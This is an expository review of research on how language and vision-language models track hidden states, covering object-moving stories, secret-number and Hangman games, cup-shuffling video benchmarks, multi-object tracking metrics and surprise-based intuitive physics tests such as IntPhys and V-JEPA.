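The boxes task reads more like a program than a story, and people would struggle to do it in their heads. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) instead uses short narratives in which a character tidies a room, moving things such as a key or a postcard among a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. The narratives have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. People answered questions on the first four levels, and models on all five.

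The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. For half of the main stories, they wrote down where an object had ended up, and for the other half they chose between two options. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50 percent on a task from that task's results. Among the rest, accuracy fell from 87.2 percent at the simplest level to 65.0 percent at the fourth for written answers, and from 89.0 to 76.0 percent when participants chose between options.

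More complex stories are also longer, so people might have answered wrongly because they forgot what they read first. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron asked about objects that appeared at different points in stories of the same complexity. An object's position had no significant effect (p = 0.10). With position taken into account, each extra level of complexity still cut the odds of a correct answer by about 41 percent.

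For models, the two-option test compared the probabilities of two continuations, one of which had the character picking up the object from the right place. Accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed near the maximum at every level. Keys are often in drawers in the text these models were trained on, so the researchers also tested versions of the stories with invented words such as "pothlard" and with improbable objects such as a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, so knowledge of where things usually go does not explain the results.

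A model might answer these questions correctly without tracking the object. In every example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last event involving the object also names the place where it ends up. A model can find that passage and ignore everything else. Asking about objects at different positions does not rule this out, because the model can find the passage wherever it is. In the printed one-object example of the two-option test, the wrong continuation also takes the photo from a drawer that the story has not mentioned, so a model that merely prefers words already in the text would favour the right answer.

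### How the question changes the verdict

Kim and colleagues found good tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code, while Drożdż and Heilbron found human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters. The two studies asked different questions. Kim and colleagues asked questions like "What is in the box?", which require a model to find everything that entered the box and check whether it left. Drożdż and Heilbron asked questions like "Where is the key?", which have one answer. If every move names the key and its destination, the key's most recent move is enough to answer.

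Exact-set scoring makes the second question even harder. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time about whether a particular object is in the box, and five objects have passed through the box. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole set right 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of the time. A model could therefore score very differently on the two tests with the same grasp of where things are. A harder version of the "where" question would include a sentence such as "she emptied the basket into the drawer", which moves the key without mentioning it. The last passage about the key would then give the wrong place.

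Accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. In the two-option test, a model only has to give the right continuation a slightly higher probability than the wrong one, even if it would never have written either. To answer freely, it must also follow the instructions and produce a single word. Training the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their free-answer accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points. The same training did not help on the two-option test, where the smallest model fell from 88.5 to 78.0 percent. Judged by free answers alone, the training would seem to have taught the models to track objects.

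Guessing also inflates the two scores by different amounts. People averaged 79.3 percent with two options and 75.3 percent with free answers. Correcting for chance lowers the two-option score to 0.59. The free-answer score falls only to 0.67 if guessers pick from the four possible places, which makes it the higher of the two.

Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 was more accurate when it listed the contents of all seven boxes than when it gave the contents of only one. Flan-T5 often stopped after the first box, so they asked it about each box separately.

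### A number the model has in mind

In all these tests, the text contains enough information to work out the answer. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, studied facts that appear nowhere in the text. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They could not know the number, but they could check whether the model's answers were consistent with it having chosen one.

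The researchers asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on up to 10 in separate copies of the conversation, 200 times for each number. If a model has settled on a number before the question and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1. For eleven of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so they almost always answered no. One version of GPT-4o came close, with a total of 1.085, but this seems to have been a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Even a total of 1 would be weak evidence that a model had chosen a number, since a system that said yes to every question with probability one tenth would also reach it.

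In another game, the model had to think of one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model not having stored a choice, but in a control where they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 145 games. Most of the failures therefore probably have another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

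In the last test, which resembles a card trick, the model is asked to think of four numbers, silently rearrange them and set one aside. At the end, the only number left should match the one set aside. Without written reasoning, most models succeeded less than 6 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials. However, a model can also pass by giving a number it tends to produce both times. About two thirds of the correct answers from o4-mini, another reasoning model, involved the number seven.

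*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) explains why an ordinary chat system has trouble keeping a secret, such as the word in a game of hangman. Its replies depend only on the visible conversation. If the conversation so far fits both "jazz" and "fizz", the system will respond to the next guess in the same way whichever word it supposedly chose. Its activations can't hold a separate record of the word, because the network computes them from the same text. Standard chat interfaces also discard a model's private reasoning after each reply, so a word chosen there is lost by the next turn.

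This argument assumes that the secret could have been either word. A system with no memory could still play a consistent game if it chose "jazz" every turn. So the proof rules out a secret that varies between identical conversations, but it does not show that contradictions are inevitable. The models that denied every number failed even though always choosing the same number, such as seven, would have kept them consistent.

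Baldelli and colleagues tested real games by having four open models host Hangman for four turns, then copying the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed and had not given that word away earlier. With no private memory, the models passed 2 to 12 percent of 50 games each. When they could keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, they passed 82 to 98 percent. With only a short private note, rewritten every turn, they passed 76 to 100 percent.

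Retaining a model's reasoning was not always enough for it to pass. In a similar game, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, Qwen3 32B passed only 16 percent of games with its reasoning retained, compared with 12 percent without, and it often gave away the diagnosis. When a model passes with private notes, the notes hold the secret, so the result provides little evidence about what its activations can store.

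### Recent models, with and without written steps

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models the same problems with and without room to write out their steps. In each problem, three people start with some points, then gain, lose or transfer points three to seven times, and the model must say how many points one of them has at the end. That person's total always ends up different from the starting number, so a model that always answered with the starting number would score zero. None of the models used a separate reasoning mode in these tests. When they were limited to 16 tokens and told to give only the final number, they got 31.7 percent right. They got 88.0 percent right when they had up to 512 tokens and were asked to write out their steps, where they could keep a running total.

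The low scores without steps have more than one cause, as these results from Hou and colleagues show:

| Model | Correct, number only (of 60) | Replies cut off by the limit | Correct, written steps (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 0 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 1 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 45 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

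Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because its replies reached the length limit every time. With the same prompt but a higher limit, and with the last number in each reply counted as its answer, it got all 60 right. Llama 3.3 70B rarely reached the limit, so its wrong answers are better evidence that the problems were difficult. In a separate set of problems, it answered only 4 of 60 correctly when the points of the people being asked about had changed, but 53 of 60 when all the changes affected other people.

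GPT-5.2's score of 56 shows that a model can combine several updates without writing out the steps. But these updates only add and subtract, so their order doesn't matter, and a model can sum them all at once when it reaches the question. With 50 or more updates and no written steps, no model got more than 2 of 20 problems right.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests newer models on much longer problems, with up to 64,000 updates. Each problem in its test set, *StateBench*, has four versions based on the same sequence of changes to a set of variables. In the easiest version, every update restates a variable's original value, so the no-change rule is always right. In the second, updates replace old values, and the last update to each variable gives the answer, as the last relevant passage did in the stories about tidying. The third version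 changes some of these overwrites to additions to the current value, so a model must combine every addition since the last overwrite. In the hardest version, pairs of variables swap values, like cups in a shell game.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the first two versions. On the two harder ones, their accuracy fell to chance once the problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. They had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from a list. A test made only of overwrites would not have revealed this weakness, however long its problems were.

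The format of a problem also affects the result. The researchers presented each problem in six formats, including computer code and instructions for filling in a spreadsheet. Some small open models were nearly perfect on the easiest version in one format but close to chance in the spreadsheet format, although the underlying updates were identical. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot track the state.

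Long problems are difficult even for a model that writes down every step. A model that makes an uncorrected mistake on one update in a thousand will get through 1,000 updates without error about 37 percent of the time, and through 5,000 less than 1 percent of the time. A model could therefore fail the longest problems while updating the state correctly at almost every step.

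## Tracking identical objects in video

A written story describes every event that changes the world state. In a video of someone shuffling cups with a ball under one of them, a system has to work out from the pixels which cups changed places before it can update the ball's position. Test designers use identical cups so that the system cannot skip both steps by matching the cups' appearance.

### How VET-Bench removes appearance

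Liu and Lee released VET-Bench in March 2026 to test vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. It consists of 50 computer-rendered videos of the shell game and 50 of three-card monte. In the shell game, one of three opaque cups lifts to show a ball, then covers it again. In the card game, the queen of hearts turns face down among cards with identical backs. After five swaps, the model must say whether the ball or queen is on the left, in the middle or on the right. A model that guessed at random would be right about one third of the time.

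Once the target is hidden, no single frame shows which object it is or which two objects are swapping. A model that relies on a few key frames and ignores the motion between them therefore has no basis for identifying the target.

The frames must also be close enough together in time for the question to have an answer. Let d be the farthest any object moves from one frame to the next, and Δ the smallest distance between any two objects. Liu and Lee require that

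2d < Δ

Suppose the cups are always at least 20 cm apart and no cup moves more than 9 cm between frames. In the next frame, each cup is within 9 cm of its previous position. No other cup can be that close to that position, because the two would then be at most 18 cm apart. Each cup therefore matches exactly one cup in the next frame. If cups could move 12 cm between frames, two of them might be within 12 cm of the same previous position, and the frames alone might not be enough to tell which was which.

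Each swap lasts two seconds, which is slightly too fast to meet Liu and Lee's own condition (2d < Δ) for a model that samples one frame per second, although they say it is slow enough. At a steady speed, each of two neighbouring cups covers half the distance between them in one second, so 2d is at least Δ. A frame from exactly halfway through the swap shows two cups that are equally far from both starting places.

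Slow sampling might therefore explain some failures, but not all. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. The models scored between 22 and 38 percent at eight frames per second, and the two smaller ones scored between 24 and 30 percent at 16 frames per second.

### The first results

All 16 existing models that Liu and Lee tested, including Google's Gemini-3-Pro, scored close to one third. On 50 videos, 95 percent of random guessers would score between about 20 and 46 percent, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

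Liu and Lee then varied the number of swaps. With no swaps, most models were nearly perfect, because the opening frames show the answer. The exceptions were Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash. When asked where the ball was at the end of the video, they often found the right cup and then described a long series of swaps that never happened. They too were nearly perfect when asked where the ball was at the start. A single swap cut most models' accuracy substantially, and with more swaps it soon fell to chance. Using only two cups didn't help, although it's then enough to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

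The written answers showed three patterns of error. Some models, such as the open model Molmo2, gave only a position. Others described the shuffle too vaguely to follow it. Kimi-K2.5, for example, wrote that the cups returned to their original positions. The three cups did end up in the same three places, but this description doesn't specify which cup is where. Gemini-3-Pro listed the swaps one by one and reasoned correctly from each to the next, but its list included swaps of the wrong cups and swaps that had not occurred.

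Molmo2 could track objects better than its one-word answers suggested. Its original training included a great deal of object tracking, and when told to track something, it writes out the object's coordinates for every half second of video. It did not do this when asked where the queen ended up. Liu and Lee then trained it on 300 short texts, each with a made-up list of coordinates followed by the matching answer. This training used no video and corrected only the final answer, so it taught the model to read the answer off the last pair of coordinates. It took three minutes on one processor and raised accuracy on VET-Bench to 91 percent.

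In one example, the queen's horizontal position, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, starts at 500, moves to 750, returns to 500 and ends at 750, and the model answers "right". The written list of coordinates holds the state, as a chain of thought does in text. When the model fails, the coordinates usually jump from one identical object to another.

### Shortcuts in other video tests

The Perception Test, an earlier collection of real videos, includes 189 clips of cup games in its test set. Liu and Lee removed clips with cups that looked different from one another, clips with transparent cups, and clips that ended with a person lifting the cups to show the answer. Gemini-3-Pro answered 36 percent of the remaining 107 correctly. On the 65 clips with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31 percent, slightly below chance.

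Liu and Lee contrast these figures with 80 percent on "the full dataset", but that cannot be the model's score on the 189 clips with one question each. Even if Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly on every removed clip, its total would have been 39 + 82 = 121 out of 189, or 64 percent. The 80 percent must include other questions, so the drop from 80 to 31 percent overstates how much the shortcuts helped. The near-chance score on the filtered clips does not depend on this comparison.

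VideoReasonBench, another test with cup games, marks each swap with red arrows drawn on the frames. A model can read an arrow from a still image, much as it would read "swap 1 and 2" in text. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 56 percent on that test and close to chance on VET-Bench. The arrows are a likely reason for the gap, but the two tests also use different videos and questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the arrows.

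Researchers have used synthetic video for such tests since at least CATER (2020), in which objects can cover and carry one another. They still use LA-CATER, a dataset derived from it, to study how models follow a hidden target. *iSEE* (2026) sorts one model's failures on LA-CATER into types that an overall accuracy figure would not distinguish. The predicted position may stay still while the hidden target moves, move while the target stays still, or go the wrong way. The model may also have been following a different object when the target disappeared, or it may predict a box that is too small.

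### Models released since March 2026

By October 2026, the best models could solve VET-Bench. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94 percent on cups and 96 percent on cards, and GPT-6.1 scored 100 percent on both. Open models from eight families scored between 22 and 40 percent. On the 107 filtered clips from the Perception Test, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2 percent and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5 percent.

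Because these videos were public before GPT-6.1's training, Yang and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers. GPT-6.1 answered correctly on all 56 card videos that they had rendered themselves and not released. They also mirrored 103 of the real clips from left to right, which changed the correct answer in 56 of them. GPT-6.1 scored 91.3 percent on the mirrored clips and 92.2 percent on the originals, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its accuracy.

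Liu and Lee's trajectory-writing model scored only 32.7 percent on the real clips, but poor tracking may be only part of the reason. The correct answer is the ball's position from the point of view of the person moving the cups, who faces the camera in 73 of the 107 videos. In those videos, a model that tracked the ball perfectly but answered from the camera's point of view would be wrong whenever the ball ended up on the left or right.

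In November, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, compared models that reason in writing with models that answer immediately. They also used longer games, and the version of the shell game from Cohen and Mooney's MET-Bench in which each swap is a still image. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Still images, 10 swaps | Still images, 50 swaps |
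|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, immediate answer | 30 | 26 | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, written reasoning | 84 | 92 | 78 | 99 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, written reasoning | 96 | 100 | 34 | 98 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training on the games, immediate answer | 100 | 100 | 37 | 92 | 38 |
| The same model with recurrence, immediate answer | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 |

With written reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on the same videos of five-swap games rose from chance to 84 percent or more. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 also reasoned before answering in Yang and colleagues' tests, so their scores do not show that they can track the ball in their activations alone.

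Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, did learn to answer immediately. Ye and colleagues trained it to name the ball's position after every group of frames as well as at the end. The intermediate answers probably explain why they succeeded and Liu and Lee, who trained a model only on final answers, did not. But the skill did not extend to longer games.

The version in the last row has an extra connection that lets each attention layer use its own output from earlier frames. This means it can keep updating the ball's position however many swaps the video contains, whereas an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to combine them. It was trained on games with at most eight swaps in video and 30 in still images, so both of its long-game scores are for games longer than those in its training. Even with this connection, it stayed near chance when Ye and colleagues trained it without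 the intermediate questions.

When Ye and colleagues trained both versions on general questions from the Perception Test, the recurrent one scored 1.8 points lower overall. It scored 7.7 points lower on questions about the order of events, perhaps because it retains the latest state better than earlier details.

### Failing to see and failing to remember

A system can lose the ball because it misses a swap or because it forgets where the ball was. With two cups, the effect of missed swaps is easy to calculate. Suppose a system has a perfect memory but misses each swap with probability ε. Two missed swaps cancel out, so the final answer is right whenever the number of misses is even. Over n swaps, the probability of this is

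(1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ) / 2

A system that detects 90 percent of the swaps between two identical objects, and makes no memory errors, would identify the right object 66 percent of the time after 5 swaps. After 16 swaps it would be right 51 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. One-swap games are more informative, because the same system would get 90 percent of them right.

With three cups, if every pair is equally likely to swap, the probability becomes

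1/3 + (2/3)(1 − ε)ⁿ

A system could instead detect every swap but lose the ball's position with probability ε at each swap, then guess a position and continue from there. It would be right if it never lost the position and right one time in three if it did so at least once, which gives exactly the same formula. The decline in accuracy with the number of swaps therefore cannot show whether a system fails to detect swaps or fails to retain the ball's position.

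The formula can still show whether errors accumulate at a constant rate. Claude Opus 5.5's 96 percent on five swaps would mean an ε of about 0.012, which predicts 88 percent on 16 swaps, but it scored 34 percent. Its five-swap score comes from only 50 videos, but even a true accuracy of 86 percent, the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval, would predict 65 percent. The longer videos must have added some other difficulty, perhaps because they had many more frames to examine.

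Researchers can test seeing and remembering separately by replacing one of the two steps, as Cohen and Mooney did in MET-Bench. GPT-4o correctly identified the swap in every still image. When it reasoned in writing about ten swaps, it scored 98.2 percent if the swaps came as text but only 36.6 percent if they came as images. When Cohen and Mooney had it first convert each image to text and then track the ball from its own transcript, its score rose to 98.2 percent. GPT-4o could therefore do each step separately but usually failed when it had to do both at once.

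Some later models do not have this problem. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 percent on the image swaps and GPT-5.2 scored 99 percent. A gap between text and images remained in Minecraft, where the model must choose which of four states follows from the player's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4 percent when the states were text and 41.8 percent when they were screenshots, where chance is 25 percent. The text descriptions list facts such as the player's exact position, which a model would have to infer from a screenshot, so the gap reflects both the format and how easy the information is to get.

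Cohen and Mooney also trained a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, on either the text or the image version of the shell game and tested it on both. Training on text raised its text score from 37.6 to 92.2 percent, but its image score stayed at chance. Training on images raised its image score to 90.4 percent and left its text score at 39.4 percent. If the model had learned to keep a single record of the ball's position that any kind of input could update, training on either version should have raised both scores. The model seems instead to have learned a procedure specific to the kind of input it was trained on.

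Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, attribute models' tracking errors mainly to perception. Their test has 1,500 questions about 834 clips of actions such as flipping pages, typing a word or packing an order. People scored 90.5 percent and Gemini-3.1 Pro about 44 percent, on a measure that gives partial credit for numerical answers close to the right one. When the researchers replaced the video in a few simple rendered tasks with a written account of every frame and event, the models scored almost perfectly. Slowing the videos down, so that each event covered more frames, helped only slightly.

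This seems to contradict Cohen and Mooney, who blame visual reasoning instead of perception. But each swap in MET-Bench is a single image designed to be easy to read. In a video, the model must notice when an event starts, which objects it involves and whether they are the same ones as before. A written account provides all of this information. Perception was the main problem on Yu and colleagues' test, but not the only one. When they compared models' reasoning with the videos, they found that models failed to recognise events, to link an object across frames and to update the state after events they had recognised.

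Yang and colleagues replaced the middle step instead. They used tracking software to follow every cup and label it with a number throughout the video. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL then only had to identify which numbered cup the ball was under just after it was hidden, and the final position of that cup gave the answer. This raised its score on the VET-Bench cup game from 28 to 100 percent. When the researchers showed it the same numbered video but asked where the ball was at the end, it scored 28 percent again. The model could identify the cup the ball went under but could not follow it from there, even with a number on each cup.

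In another variation, the model received the correct tracking result in words together with the shuffled video. It scored 38 percent, compared with 100 percent from the words alone, so it failed to use information it had been given. The tracking system can also lower the score of a model that can already follow the cups. GPT-6.1 scored 92.5 percent on the real clips by itself and 71.0 percent with the tracking system.

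A test can also omit images. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) uses a five-cup shell game in which the network receives each cup's coordinates at every moment and a signal showing where the ball starts. Failure at this game cannot be due to trouble detecting the cups in an image, but the network must still work out from the coordinates which cup is which.

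### Colour and motion

An object's appearance can affect how a model judges its movement, and using identical objects also guards against this. Gao and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier on WM-ABench, a set of 23 kinds of question about simulated scenes. Almost all the models were close to chance at telling apart the paths that objects took. On a smaller set of questions from real images and videos, eight models recognised colours and shapes at least 97 percent of the time but picked the right path only 23 to 40 percent of the time, where chance was 25 percent.

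The models' tendency to judge blue objects as faster than green ones came to light because the simulator can change one attribute and hold the rest fixed. Gao and colleagues measure such effects by how far accuracy varies around its average as one attribute changes:

(1/N) Σ |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄

Here pᵢ is the accuracy under the i-th of N variations, such as a colour, and p̄ is the average accuracy. If a model is right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time about red, green and blue objects, the result is (10 + 0 + 10) / (3 × 70), or about 10 percent. A model that ignored colour would score zero, apart from random variation. When models counted objects, changing the objects' colour gave values from 5 percent for Gemini-1.5 Pro to 17 percent for Qwen2.5-VL.

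These perception errors do not fully explain why the models were bad at predicting what would happen next. When Gao and colleagues looked only at scenes where the models had answered every relevant perception question correctly, accuracy at predicting collisions, slides and drops changed by between −1.1 and +4.0 percentage points.

### Scoring a tracker that labels every frame

In the cup game, the system answers one question at the end. Tracking software instead draws a box or outline around every object in every frame and gives each a label, and its usual scores can be high even when it has completely lost track of which object is which. Suppose a tracker draws perfect boxes around two cups for 100 frames, labeling them A and B, but swaps the labels after frame 60 and never swaps them back.

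MOTA, short for multiple object tracking accuracy, subtracts three kinds of error from a perfect score: missed objects, false detections and changes of label. It divides the errors by the number of object appearances, which here is 2 × 100. The tracker misses nothing and invents nothing, and each cup changes label once:

MOTA = 1 − (0 + 0 + 2)/200 = 0.99

MOTA mainly rewards finding the objects. It penalises the exchange once for each cup and ignores the 40 frames of wrong labels that follow.

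IDF1 matches each label to one object for the whole video, choosing the pairing that makes the most frames correct. The best choice here is to match each label to the cup it started on, which makes 60 frames correct for each cup, or 120 in total. The other 80 labels count both as false identifications and as missed ones:

IDF1 = (2 × 120) / (2 × 120 + 80 + 80) = 0.60

This score rewards keeping the same label on the same object for as much of the video as possible.

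HOTA, or higher order tracking accuracy, combines detection and labelling. For each correct box, it takes the number of frames in which that cup and that label occur together, and divides by the number in which either occurs. In the first 60 frames, cup 1 has label A. They occur together in 60 frames, cup 1 has label B in another 40, and label A is on cup 2 in another 40. The result is 60/140, or 0.43. In the last 40 frames, it is 40/160, or 0.25. The average over all frames is 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.36. HOTA is the square root of this average times the detection score, which is 1:

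HOTA = √(1 × 0.36) = 0.60

HOTA averages scores over several thresholds for how closely a box must fit, but with perfect boxes every threshold gives the same score. It combines how well a tracker detects objects with how consistently each object keeps its label, so a tracker cannot make up for failing at one by excelling at the other.

Final identity accuracy is the share of objects that have the right label in the last frame. Both labels are wrong, so it is 0. This is the score that corresponds to the question in the cup game. Moving or reversing the exchange shows how little the other measures reveal about it:

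| What happens to the labels | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Final identity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged after frame 60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Exchanged after frame 95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Exchanged after frame 60, corrected after frame 70 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1 |

The tracker in the second row beats the one in the third on every standard measure but mislabels both cups at the end. Final identity accuracy can also miss errors, since a tracker that mistakenly swaps the labels twice still scores 1.

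Real systems also lose track of which object is which while still detecting the objects well. *The generator is the tracker* (2026) describes a video generator that follows dancers by painting each one a different colour. When a version trained on 49-frame clips produced 121 frames, the outlines stayed accurate, but the identity score IDF1 fell from 0.549 in the first 49 frames to 0.312 in the rest.

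Long disappearances seem to be a common cause of identity switches. *LVMT* (2026) compares the 20 videos in which one model switched identities most often with the 20 in which it did so least. The first group had about ten objects per video, compared with three in the second, and at least one object was out of sight in 63 percent of frames, compared with 13 percent. Crowded videos also have more lookalikes and more labels to get wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disappearances.

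When a tracker switches to a lookalike, the error is also hard to catch afterwards. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) calls this the hardest failure to detect, because the object in the current frame is well outlined and only an earlier picture of the target shows it is the wrong one. With identical cups, an earlier picture would not help, so a checker would have to follow the cups' movements itself.

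## Surprise at possible and impossible events

Many video models only predict the missing or future parts of a video, so a tester cannot ask them where a ball went. Researchers instead measure surprise scores, the counterpart of looking times in infant research.

### Turning prediction error into a score

The test uses a matched pair of videos in which a ball rolls behind a screen. When the screen drops, the ball is still there in the possible video but missing from the impossible one. The model predicts each video a short stretch at a time, and a program records how far each prediction is from what the video shows next. The model gets the pair right if the error is larger for the impossible video.

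Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of Meta's V-JEPA 2. The model's predictor works with the encoder's activations instead of pixels, so it does not have to predict every detail of a texture. For a stretch of video that starts at frame t, the surprise score is

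S_t = ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖₁

The predictor receives the first C frames, called the context, and predicts the activations for the next M frames, ẑ_t. The encoder computes z_t from the frames that actually follow. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The tester repeats this along the video and combines the scores into one, usually by taking their average or maximum.

### The sets of four in IntPhys

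A model might predict some frames badly only because they are crowded or brightly coloured. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) controls for this with rendered videos in sets of four. Each video starts with one or two objects, a screen rises and hides them, and the screen then falls to show one or two objects. Combining the two beginnings with the two endings gives two possible videos (one object stays one, two stay two) and two impossible ones (one becomes two, two become one). Together, the two possible videos contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones.

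If a model's surprise at the ending does not depend on the beginning, its total surprise is the same for the two possible videos as for the two impossible ones. Both totals are a₁ + b₁ + a₂ + b₂, where a₁ and a₂ are its surprise at the two beginnings, and b₁ and b₂ are its surprise at the two endings. When a tester compares each possible video with each impossible one, the model is more surprised by the impossible video in exactly two of the four comparisons, apart from ties. A model that can't connect the frames before the screen rose with those after it therefore scores 50 percent, however surprising it rates single frames.

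The IntPhys benchmark tests object permanence, constancy of shape and continuity of motion. In half of the scenarios, the violation happens in plain view. These violations are easier to detect without any knowledge of objects, because a ball that vanishes in view causes an abrupt change between neighbouring frames. In the other half, the violation happens behind a screen, so there is no such change. In the hardest videos, an object disappears behind one screen and reappears from behind a second, so comparing the first and last frames does not reveal the violation either.

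Riochet and colleagues use two scoring rules. The relative rule counts a set of four videos as correct if the impossible videos have a higher total surprise score than the possible ones. The absolute rule ignores the sets and measures how often a random impossible video gets a higher surprise score than a random possible one. The absolute rule is harder to do well on, because a possible video of a busy scene can be harder to predict than an impossible video of a simple scene.

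Their own networks predicted the outlines of objects. In tests of object permanence, a network that predicted five frames ahead had a relative error rate of 9 percent when the violation was visible and 49 percent when it was hidden. A version that predicted 35 frames ahead did no better on hidden violations, with a rate of 52 percent.

People also found IntPhys hard. Riochet and colleagues asked 540 online participants to rate single videos for plausibility. When the violation was visible, error rates were 18 percent for permanence, 22 percent for shape and 28 percent for continuity. When it was hidden, the rates were 30, 30 and 47 percent, the last of which is close to guessing.

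### V-JEPA's results

V-JEPA got 98 percent of the pairs right on the public development set of IntPhys. It scored 66 percent on GRASP, which uses rendered scenes to test more kinds of violation, and 62 percent on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These did little better than untrained networks.

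Untrained networks make a better baseline than 50 percent because some test videos differ in ways other than the violation. On GRASP, the untrained networks averaged 54 percent on object permanence and 58 percent on whether objects need support. A smaller V-JEPA, trained five times from different starting points, averaged 71 percent on permanence and 98 percent on support. It showed no significant gain over the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions. On InfLevel, it scored higher than they did on permanence (72 percent to 53 percent) but not on gravity or solidity.

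For those last two properties, InfLevel shows the container in a separate clip beforehand, and a viewer who has not seen that clip can't know whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so its failure on these tests may result as much from lacking that information as from not understanding the physics.

V-JEPA got over 70 percent of IntPhys pairs right for every property even when trained on only 128 hours of unique footage, mostly tutorials. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics by predicting activations, without built-in knowledge of objects.

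### How the scoring rule changes the result

The same predictions can receive very different scores. Garrido and colleagues report results on the private IntPhys test set for two sizes of V-JEPA and two ways of combining the surprise scores. The table shows accuracy on pairs, in percent, for violations that happen behind a screen:

| Model and rule | Object permanence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
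| Larger V-JEPA, average surprise | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Larger V-JEPA, maximum surprise | 91.8 | 74.4 |
| Smaller V-JEPA, average surprise | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| Smaller V-JEPA, maximum surprise | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| People | 85.0 | 60.0 |

The smaller model is either far better than people at detecting hidden breaks in continuity or slightly worse, depending on the rule.

Suppose a model's surprise in five successive stretches of a possible video is 2, 6, 2, 2, 2. The 6 comes from a ball rolling into view, which nobody could have predicted. In the matching impossible video, the scores are 2, 6, 2, 4, 2, and the 4 comes from the violation. The impossible video has the higher average, 3.2 compared with 2.8, so the model gets the pair right if the test compares averages. The maximum is 6 in both videos, so comparing maximums would not distinguish them.

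For single videos, the maximum surprise can be a better measure than the average. A busy possible scene might score 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, and a quiet impossible one 1, 1, 1, 6, 1. The impossible scene has the lower average, 2 against 4, but the higher maximum, 6 against 4. When Garrido and colleagues scored single videos by their maximum surprise, the larger V-JEPA had an error rate of 28 percent on hidden violations of permanence, close to the 30 percent for people. Its near-perfect accuracy on pairs depends on having a matched video for comparison.

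Context length also matters. With 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, a context of two frames covers about a quarter of a second and leaves 1.9 seconds to predict. Garrido and colleagues found that short contexts usually worked best. They suggest that it may be easier for a predictor to keep track of a visible red ball through a long prediction than to recall a ball that was hidden before the prediction began. If so, a high score may show that the model predicts well after seeing the object, but reveal little about whether it remembers an object that is already out of sight.

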